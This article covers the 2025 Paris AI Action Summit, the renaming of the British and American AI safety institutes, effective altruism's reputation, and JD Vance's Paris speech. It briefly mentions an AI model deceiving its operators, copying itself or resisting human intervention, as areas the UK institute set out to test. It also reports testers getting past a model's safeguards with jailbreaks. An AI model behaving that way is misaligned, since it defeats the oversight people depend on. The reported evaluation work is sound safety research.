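# The 2025 Paris AI summit and the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

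## Background: safety institutes, effective altruism and the explanations in dispute

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that began with the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. The Paris summit produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), which the United States and Britain refused to sign (Business Standard). On 14 February, three days after the summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). On 3 June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation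 (CAISI) (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The US government changed the name again in autumn 2026, and the institute's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

A Labour government in London and a Republican administration in Washington dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes within four months of each other. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a paper on the limits of model testing, says that each change had its own cause and that the two share only a direction, away from checking models for catastrophic risk before release. Whether the causes were separate is disputed, and settling the question requires knowing what "safety" originally covered.

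### What "safety" meant at Bletchley Park

British ministers used the word "safety" in both a wide and a narrow sense from the beginning. On 26 October 2023, a week before the first summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke about the dangers of AI at the Royal Society in London. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) lists chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, and then, as the least likely and most extreme case, a complete loss of human control. Sunak quoted a statement in which hundreds of AI experts ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. He placed social harms such as bias and misinformation at the least extreme end of the range.

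The summit at Bletchley Park had a narrower agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as someone using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control, in which advanced systems fail to follow human values and intentions.

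Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also raised bias, privacy and fairness in a passage on AI in daily life, and called for governance that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". The British and American governments had therefore already been using the language of growth alongside "safety" before they used it in 2025.

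The emphasis was contentious even at the time. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the meeting had caused a fair amount of controversy by moving long-term risks to the front of the discussion, though they still judged it a substantive contribution. The complaint that "safety" stood for remote and speculative dangers therefore dates from the first summit, before the changes of government.

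### What a safety institute does

Sunak announced the British institute in the same speech. He argued that until then only the companies building AI models had been testing them, and that the public should not rely on firms "marking their own homework". Only governments, he said, could properly assess the risks to national security. He also declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. He thus presented the institute as something a government could do before it was ready to regulate, which is hard to reconcile with the later American complaint that such institutes were a vehicle for regulation.

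"AI Safety Institute" was already the British organisation's third name. It had started as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then become the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. It had £100 million of public money. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says this was far more than the American and EU equivalents received.

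Ministers described its work in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the institute was to pursue it by testing advanced systems, doing basic research on safety and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its early tests would fall into four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that could help an attacker with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, weapons or large-scale disinformation;
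- societal impacts, such as biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and of its protection against theft or tampering;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

This list is the baseline for judging the later changes. The founding paper contains the sentence "Both AI safety and security are in scope", so the name Kyle chose in 2025 introduced no new subject. It could, however, narrow the old mandate, and the most exposed part was the second area on the list, which includes bias and discrimination.

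According to the paper, the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe or bear responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

The American institute followed within days. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023, while visiting Britain for the summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The institute was to evaluate dangerous capabilities, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. It was also to write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content and identifying "harmful algorithmic discrimination". It would issue no rules itself,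 but its guidance was meant for agencies that could, and it covered discrimination as well as weapons. The founding announcement therefore included work that opponents of regulation or of anti-bias efforts could object to.

The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also tied the new institute to President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that week. The institute would support the tasks the order gave the department. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report training runs and safety tests to the government. A later president who wanted to undo the order would eventually have to decide what to do with the institute.

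Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a commentary from another Washington think tank, describes the institute's practical work. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its findings could inform a release, but it had no means of holding one back. On 19 November it published its evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers measured the model's biological and cyber skills, its ability in software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards, and compared it with an earlier Sonnet and two OpenAI models. The new model was more capable in every area, and testers got past its safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer what it should refuse. The institute published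 a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, thirteen days after the company released the full model.

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, a focus on evaluation and no regulatory powers. Such an institute depends on goodwill, so it has good reason to care what its name suggests. Companies can stop cooperating with it, and the American institute also had a weak legal basis. In March 2025 Brookings described that institute as temporary and urged Congress to authorise it by statute.

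The institutes began to form a network at the second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which records a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. They envisaged sharing evaluations, using compatible methods and exchanging information about models and incidents. Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched the network at the summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Its members first met in San Francisco that November, where nine countries and the EU adopted the mission statement in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. China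 had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Seoul statement or join the network. Cooperation on safety had therefore already narrowed to a smaller group of partners under the Biden administration and a Conservative government in London.

### Effective altruism and its reputation

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how their time and money can do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how EA spread in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy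 and online communities. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare.

Effective altruists became interested in AI through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Longtermists reason that if future people count morally, and there may be a great many of them, then even a small chance of an irreversible disaster outweighs a good deal of present suffering. Many effective altruists thought advanced AI could cause such a disaster, so they gave very high priority to preventing it.

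The effective altruism (EA) movement brought money and people to AI safety. Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and EA-linked groups have for years funded research on keeping AI under human control. *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run the company, has identified as an effective altruist. Many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. A government that wanted to test frontier models in 2023 had to recruit from a small pool of specialists in which the movement was well represented. The movement's overlap with this pool became the subject of a public quarrel in April 2024, when Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute, an appointment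 recorded in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Effective altruism and concern about AI safety overlap, but they are not the same. The extinction statement that Sunak quoted came from hundreds of AI experts, and a person can fear misuse or loss of control of AI without having any view on how to give to charity.

Two events damaged effective altruism's reputation before any of the renamings. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's best-known donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against Altman had ties to effective altruism, and many in Silicon Valley blamed the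 movement for the episode.

Open hostility from the American government came later. In mid-September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a campaign that casts effective altruists as the enemy. Williams (2026) criticizes the movement from the opposite side, objecting in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that it has grown too close to the AI companies.

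The American attacks began fifteen months after Lutnick's statement, in a week when leading figures in the industry were calling for slower development, so it would be a mistake to assume that they reflect attitudes in 2025. Nolan and Forlini interpret them as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation. If they are right, the dislike of regulation came first and the movement was a convenient target, rather than stigma against the movement driving policy.

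### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest EA explanation is that politicians wanted to drop the word "safety" because it had become identified with effective altruism. In that case, one would expect officials explaining the change to mention the movement, or a stand-in such as "doomers", at least in speeches, interviews or leaked messages. One would also expect people with ties to the movement to lose their posts or be passed over, and the same government to keep its distance from companies and funders with similar ties. A message from the time that connects the name with the movement would be strong evidence. A dismissal would be weaker evidence, because new administrations remove their predecessors' appointees for many reasons.

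Officials may have disliked the word "safety" for other reasons. By 2025 it could suggest content moderation, which many American conservatives regard as censorship, or anti-bias work, or more rules for business. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and the British press release rules out work on "bias or freedom of speech". Brookings made a milder objection in March 2025: "safety institute" was a misnomer, since NIST's own framework treats safety as only one component of trustworthy AI, and the phrase called up "science fantasy fears" of runaway machines. The same commentary urged keeping the institute, so it was possible to dislike the name and still value the work. If this explanation is right, the institutes would be expected to drop the word and the work on bias but keep testing for weapons and cyber risks.

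A government that objected only to censorship would have no reason to change loss-of-control research, while one that objected to talk of doom would want to end it or at least make it less visible. Outsiders would find the second motive hard to distinguish from hostility to effective altruism. What happened to this research after each renaming is therefore better evidence of the government's motives than the announcements.

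A third explanation is geopolitics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning, apparently at a fraction of the cost, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion. If geopolitics drove the renamings, they should follow events like this one or signals from an ally, and the texts should mention adversaries, allies or dominance. Some of them do. Lutnick's list of tasks includes assessing "adversary AI systems" and securing American dominance of international standards, while Kyle made the British announcement at the Munich Security Conference and promised protection for allies' citizens as well as Britain's own. But such phrases are easy to include, particularly in Washington, so they are weak evidence, and an event a few days before an announcement may have determined its date without causing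 the decision. New tasks that make sense only under rivalry are stronger evidence if the institute then carries them out.

Another explanation is that each renaming followed a change of government and matched the new government's other policies. Conservatives had founded the British institute and Democrats the American one; Labour took office in July 2024 and Donald Trump returned in January 2025. The American timing fits this explanation. On his third day back, Trump revoked Biden's order and called for a review, within 180 days, of everything done under it, and Lutnick made his announcement within that period. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, sees the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The British timing fits less well, because Labour kept the Conservative name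 for seven months. The explanation is also too easy to satisfy, since almost anything a new government does can be matched to its programme afterwards, and it does not explain why "safety" was dropped when other words were kept.

The last possibility is that the institutes' supporters wanted the change, or at least made use of it. Staff who expected a hostile government to close their institute might look for a name under which the same tests could go on, and sympathetic officials or legislators might help. If so, the people, company agreements and methods should have stayed the same, and there should be some trace of insiders or allies proposing a new name beforehand. Supporters did stress continuity. Kyle promised that the British institute's work "won't change". In Washington, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans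 for Responsible Innovation, credited bipartisan support for "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". But continuity alone is weak evidence, since a government that disliked only the word "safety" would also leave the testing in place. Knowing who first suggested the new name would help more, but governments seldom publish that.

More than one of these explanations may be true, since the name and the mandate may have changed for different reasons. For example, an American official could have removed "safety" out of dislike of regulation, while rivalry with China led officials to add foreign models to the list of things to test and friends of the institute saved its staff. It helps to ask separately why the old word was dropped, why the new one was chosen, why the tasks changed (where they did) and why it happened when it did. Both governments removed "safety",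 but Britain replaced it with "security" and the United States with "standards and innovation", so even a shared reason for the removal would not explain the replacements.

Neither the British press release of February 2025 nor the American statement of June 2025 mentions effective altruism. This is weak evidence against the stigma explanation, because most voters knew little about the movement and a minister who wanted to distance the government from it had little to gain by saying so. Suppose, for illustration, that a government motivated by the stigma would leave the movement out of its press release 80% of the time, and a government with other motives 99% of the time. The omission then lowers the odds of the stigma explanation by about a fifth, whereas a single mention would have multiplied them by twenty. When American officials attacked the movement by name in September 2026, they did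 so in social media posts and television interviews. Such remarks, and decisions about whom to hire or dismiss, are more likely to reveal the motive than the founding documents of a renamed institute.

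## How France turned a safety summit into an action summit

### The name came before the American election

The French summit had its new name by 21 May 2024, more than five months before Donald Trump won that year's US presidential election. On that day the governments at the Seoul summit agreed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In its last paragraph they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The Biden administration therefore accepted a summit without "safety" in its title, as did Rishi Sunak's government, which had started the series.

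President Emmanuel Macron had decided to host the event well before that. His special envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecommunications executive, told the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025 that he made the decision more than a year earlier, after Bletchley Park (*Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). A news report that Modern Ghana carried before the Seoul meeting still described her task as organising the next AI "safety summit". That may have been the reporter's phrase, so France may have renamed the event that spring or may never have used the British title.

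South Korea had left "safety" out of its summit's name before France did, and had added innovation and inclusion as themes, as Pouget (2024) pointed out in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment.

Bouverot explained the choice on 19 July 2024 in a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". Her other reason was that, after two summits, the organisers wanted to tell people "that you're not just meeting to meet". She also said that nobody yet knew how the American election would turn out.

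Bouverot's answer is good evidence of motive because she was in charge of the summit and gave it on the record seven months before the event, when she had no new American government to please. It fits the explanation that officials had their own reasons for disliking the word, in this case that it sounded discouraging. She did not mention effective altruism, and her answer does not depend on it.

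A change of government in France does not explain the summit's new focus, at least not in any simple way. Macron had been president since 2017, and France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under him. He replaced his prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, in January 2024, but she had set up the AI commission whose ideas Bouverot carried into the summit. France was a new host with an existing agenda. According to Pouget, Macron had been promoting openness in AI since at least 2018.

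### What France wanted from it

The French government had put its doubts about the Bletchley agenda in writing before the summit was named. Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired the AI commission, which reported to Macron in March 2024. According to Pouget, its members largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype and called existential risk hypothetical. They also suspected that talk of danger served to justify barriers to entry that would let the dominant companies, most of them American, consolidate their lead.

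The commission's example was a rule in Biden's executive order that made American providers of computing infrastructure report to the government when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign AI, help economic espionage and reinforce American domination, though Pouget notes that the order put reporting duties on American developers too. The commission's own worries included concentration of power over AI, disruption of work and the erasure of languages and cultures. So France did have a geopolitical motive, but it concerned American dominance at least as much as China. Pouget describes the French position as partly a reaction against the "securitization" of AI by Washington and London, meaning their treatment of it as a security matter. French officials who held that view had no reason to prefer the word "security" to "safety".

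France also had a company to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up, builds language models and releases many of them openly for anyone to download and adapt. In late 2023, within weeks of endorsing a warning about catastrophic harm from the most capable models, the French government worked with Germany and Italy to loosen the binding rules that the EU was negotiating for such models in its AI Act. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) recounts that supporters of the three governments argued the Act could be lethal for Mistral and other promising European firms. France voted for the law in the end, after pressing for amendments, but Pouget writes that France "almost sank" it.

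Yet in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, France and China issued a joint declaration that, in Neuillé's summary, addressed safety and existential risks. Neuillé sees this as an example of Macron's habit of pursuing two aims "en même temps" (at the same time). The French may also have taken such declarations lightly because they were not binding.

Attracting investment was the most open of the motives. On the day leaders agreed the Seoul text, Macron joined them by video from the Élysée Palace. Davies (2024) reported for Euronews that he also told technology executives at the palace that day that Paris would become "the city of artificial intelligence", and announced new AI investment. In her July interview, Bouverot mentioned Choose France, the yearly event at Versailles where the president courts foreign investors, and said other European countries were asking for something similar.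 On the eve of the summit, The Japan Times (2025) observed that the announcements could have been mistaken for Choose France.

Macron announced the summit's headline figure, €109 billion of private investment in AI, on French television on 9 February 2025. He called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the American data-centre project for which President Trump had announced $500 billion of private money over four years, according to Piquard, in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*. The two sums are comparable relative to population, at about €1,600 per person in France and $1,500 in the United States. Both were pledges, and Macron gave no timetable for the French one beyond "the years to come".

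Macron had told CNN a few days earlier, as Ataman and Quest reported, that Europe was "not in the race today" and that he feared it would merely consume other countries' AI. He closed the summit's first day with a speech to investors and executives. According to the transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he offered them 35 sites for data centres and surplus nuclear electricity, answering Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". He also promised simpler rules and permits issued at the speed with which Notre-Dame was rebuilt. He left regulation and the protection of the public interest for the next day's session with heads of government, and did not mention catastrophic risk.

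DeepSeek strengthened this case but cannot have created it, because the company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit and eight months after the new name appeared in the Seoul text. Bouverot told deputies that the organisers had fixed the session titles well over two weeks earlier and had not chosen the words for political reasons. She was answering a deputy who suspected that a panel on "efficient" governance borrowed from Trump's new efficiency department. She saw DeepSeek's success as proof that open source gave newcomers a cheaper and more agile route, which Mistral had taken. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself at the same hearing, cautioned that DeepSeek was not purely open source, since it had not published all its data.

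Other French officials used the episode in much the same way. In his preface to the government's AI plan, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the prime minister presented DeepSeek as a reason for France to be more ambitious. At a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the €109 billion pledged to France and the €200 billion for the EU as a whole were measured against Stargate and DeepSeek.

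### Five tracks, and safety inside one of them

The organisers divided the work into five tracks:

- **Public interest AI.** The aim was open public infrastructure for AI, in the summary by the law firm behind Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025). Bouverot called this the main deliverable. She wanted to help countries without an AI industry get computing power, data and practical training, and the organisers planned a foundation with €2.5 billion over five years.
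- **The future of work.** Bouverot expected a few jobs to vanish, a few to appear and something like 80% to change. She proposed that governments share examples of good practice, such as Germany's talks with unions.
- **Innovation and culture.** This covered start-ups and research outside the American and Chinese giants, and the position of artists. Macron promised to go on defending copyright.
- **Trust in AI.** Safety belonged here, with testing and cybersecurity.
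- **Global governance.** A working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups met for seven months to map what AI governance needed, according to its chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Nocetti put the number of existing governance initiatives at more than 300.

Safety had thus gone from the subject of the first summit to part of one of five tracks, and its treatment was milder. Bouverot told her Washington interviewer that the safety work should continue but that companies should make no further voluntary commitments; the summit would take stock of the existing ones. She wanted public rankings of how models do on privacy or in Spanish and French, and accepted that each country would keep its national security tests to itself. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, presented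 its findings in the trust track. Its *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) gave equal weight to the risks of AI and its opportunities for cybersecurity. The programme left out the possibility that an AI system might escape human control, which had been half of the Bletchley agenda.

Bouverot had a reason for that omission. She told an interviewer shortly before the summit that there was no evidence of such a risk at present, and that the British had held their summit during a "science fiction moment" brought on by ChatGPT. When she opened the Paris summit, she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", as China Daily (2025) reported. She praised the earlier summits as diplomacy, saying in July that they had done "a great job" of bringing people together and agreeing commitments, but that at some point one had to stop adding more commitments.

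On the second day, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, still opened her address by calling the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety", then praised its focus on action (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

### The safety business that was due in Paris

Two pieces of work from the earlier summits were due in Paris. The first was the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, led the experts who wrote it, with the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. They published it in January 2025, in time for the summit. The report records that experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve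 attention.

The report received little attention in Paris. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, complained in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that it was discussed in "a back room". AI for Good, a United Nations platform, was more sympathetic to the hosts and described the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a more pragmatic approach to safety that "looked to tools not rules". Both accounts agree that the report did not fit the summit it was written for. The final statement does not mention it, though the signatories reaffirmed their support for a separate scientific panel at the UN.

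The summit was also a deadline for AI companies. In Seoul, sixteen developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework by the time of the French summit. The framework would set out how the company would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and what it would do if a model came near that level. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the summit or as it opened, so the deadline had some effect. Other signatories had published nothing when the summit closed. In the Paris statement, governments only "note the voluntary commitments launched there", without listing who had complied or setting a new date.

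### A French institute and the word "sécurité"

A week before the summit, France founded its own evaluation body, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). Neuillé dates the announcement to 3 February and calls the body the equivalent of an AI safety institute. INESIA links existing state bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. In its AI plan, the government presents INESIA as a way to "créer la confiance" (create trust) so that the French will adopt AI.

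The "sécurité" in the name can mean either "safety" or "security". The official French version of the Paris statement, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is a translation from English. It translates the Bletchley "AI Safety Summit" as a summit on "la sécurité de l'IA", and "Trust and Safety" as "la confiance et la sécurité". It uses a second word only where the two English words appear side by side, translating "safe, secure" as "sûre, sécurisée". "Sécurité" is the usual choice, but French also has the noun "sûreté". The Institut Montaigne think tank's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) used that noun for the foreign safety institutes when it warned that France was falling behind them.

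A French civil servant could well translate "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" with the same words, so it would be wrong to count INESIA as an early case of the move from "safety" to "security" that Britain made eleven days later. The French government founded INESIA to evaluate AI models in the same weeks that it was giving safety a smaller place at the summit, so its dislike of the word as a theme did not extend to testing.

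### The statement, and a count of its words

The organisers had a text ready before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note dated 7 February, sent it to EU delegations for adoption in Paris. Fifty-eight states, including China and India, signed the final version, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign.

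The signatories set six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, work, sustainability and international cooperation. They launched a platform for public interest AI with nine founding countries, including Kenya, Chile and Germany. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and proposed a network of observatories to study jobs. They called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on safety. The English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada does not contain the words "frontier", "misuse" or "catastrophic", or mention the safety institutes that the signatories had supported in Seoul.

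The table shows the drift in how often each term appears per 1,000 words in the body of each leaders' text, with the raw number in brackets. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but exclude "safe", "secure", "innovative" and "cybersecurity".

| Text | Words | safety | security | risk | innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | about 1,135 | 10.6 (12) | 0.9 (1) | 15.9 (18) | 1.8 (2) |
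| Seoul, May 2024 | about 682 | 11.7 (8) | 0 (0) | 5.9 (4) | 4.4 (3) |
| Paris, February 2025 | about 796 | 5.0 (4) | 0 (0) | 1.3 (1) | 3.8 (3) |

The rate is the raw number divided by the length, times 1,000. For "risk" at Bletchley, that is 18 ÷ 1,135 × 1,000 ≈ 15.9.

Use of the word "risk" in the summit declarations fell by almost two thirds between Bletchley and Seoul and by nearly four fifths again between Seoul and Paris, so the decline began under the British and Korean hosts. "Safety" held steady in Seoul and then halved in Paris. France did not simply replace "safety" with "innovation", which rose mostly in Seoul and was slightly rarer in Paris. "Security" appears only once, in the phrase "food security" in the Bletchley text that the UK government published, so the declarations were not the source of the word in the British institute's new name.

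The numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. One more mention of "risk" would double the Paris rate. The count also does not distinguish names from commitments, and one of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris text is in the title of the Bletchley summit. The only mention of "risk" concerns "information integrity", which was a side issue in 2023. The three texts are not fully comparable either, because in Seoul the leaders put much of the safety work into an annex and the companies put theirs into a separate document, which lowers the rates for the declaration itself. The count can show that drafters changed their vocabulary and roughly when, but not why, or whether any laboratory or ministry changed what it did.

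According to RUSI, the *Times* of London reported that the Americans had demanded a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published text does not mention existential risk but contains a good deal on the other two. If the report is right, the French conceded only the point they least wanted to defend, since Bouverot's commission had called existential risk hypothetical almost a year earlier.

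### The critics and the reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, compared the summit to the point in a film when an approaching asteroid is visible in the sky and some people still say it does not exist. He thought Paris had partly undone the promising work of Bletchley. "Asteroid denial is back in full swing," he said in the press report *‘Engine of inequality’*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, said before the meeting that people concerned about safety felt France had made it less of a priority. To him, France appeared to be trying to press ahead without imposing obligations on companies that wanted to do business there.

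Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity in a statement on its closing day. He argued that time was short, and RUSI quotes his forecast that AI systems better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2026 and "almost certainly" by 2030. If he is right, governments have few yearly summits left in which to prepare, and devoting one to investment is a real loss. Anthropic sells AI systems and gains from the belief that more powerful ones are close, though he was asking for more scrutiny of firms like his own.

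The organisers denied that they had abandoned safety. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* described the event as building on the advances of Bletchley and Seoul. Bouverot said they were broadening the conversation, and told the French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" while helping AI develop towards good outcomes. Elsewhere she said that no summit could solve everything, and that hers would work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

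Bengio disagreed with Bouverot on that last point. He said he completely embraced the organisers' concern for poorer countries. But his own report had recorded no consensus on loss of control, and he and Bouverot drew opposite conclusions from that. She left the subject off the programme until there was evidence. He invoked the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a grave and irreversible harm before the science is settled, as they have done with human cloning and in parts of environmental law. Waiting for evidence works when a danger can be detected in time to correct it, but if Bengio is right about loss of control, there might be no conclusive evidence until an accident has happened.

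The claim that the summit broadened the conversation is only partly true. The Paris statement covered jobs, energy use and market concentration, none of which had been prominent at Bletchley. But many critics of the 2023 agenda had wanted more attention to harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, and RUSI found discussion of current harms in Paris "notably muted" as well.

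## Vance's speech in Paris and the American and British refusals to sign

### A delegation without the institute

The Trump administration sent nobody from the US AI Safety Institute to Paris. Three sources described the plans in Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), published three days before the summit opened. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included Lynne Parker, the principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sriram Krishnan, the office's senior adviser on AI. The administration also cancelled trips by officials from Homeland Security and from the Commerce Department, which houses the institute.

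The cancellations covered two whole departments, so they are weak evidence of hostility to the institute in particular. Trump had been back in office for less than three weeks and may have wanted his own people to attend. The absence was still a loss, because other countries' safety institutes were active at the summit's hundred or so side events, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Rumours also circulated at the summit that the American institute would soon lose the word "safety" from its name.

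### What Vance objected to

Vance spoke on 11 February, in what CSIS calls his first foreign address. He began by saying he would discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the theme of the first summit. He spoke for about fifteen and a half minutes, and the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) runs to 2,364 words. The table groups his complaints and warnings by type and gives each type's rough share of the speaking time, based on the transcript's timestamps.

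| Subject | Vance's words | Share of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Caution and regulation cost growth | "could kill a transformative industry" | 25–30% |
| European rules burden American firms | "tightening the screws on US tech companies" | about 10% |
| Hostile states steal and misuse AI | "weaponized AI software to rewrite history" | about 10% |
| AI carries ideological bias and serves censorship | "authoritarian censorship" | about 8% |
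| Safety rules protect incumbent companies | "for the benefit of the incumbent" | about 4% |

Vance spent most of the remaining time on American workers, energy, chips and courtesies to the hosts. Some passages could be counted in more than one row. For example, Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for making American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". If that passage counts as a complaint about censorship, the share for bias and censorship rises to about 12% and the share for European rules falls to about 6%.

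Vance's main argument was economic. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said that a new industrial revolution would never arrive if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. As evidence, he said he expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world might spend on AI in 2028, and he credited the country's "open regulatory environment". But American companies built much of that lead while Biden's executive order was in force and the institute was testing their models, so the figure is weak evidence that this kind of safety work holds back investment.

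Vance added that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs, and that some found it easier to block European users. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an admiring response from the free-market think tank, describes the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precautionary regulation.

Vance's complaint about bias concerned what AI models produce. He said that governments, businesses and nonprofit organisations had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas", citing image generators that depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. This complaint had little to do with the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park, but it was relevant to the American institute, whose founding remit included guidance on discrimination by algorithms.

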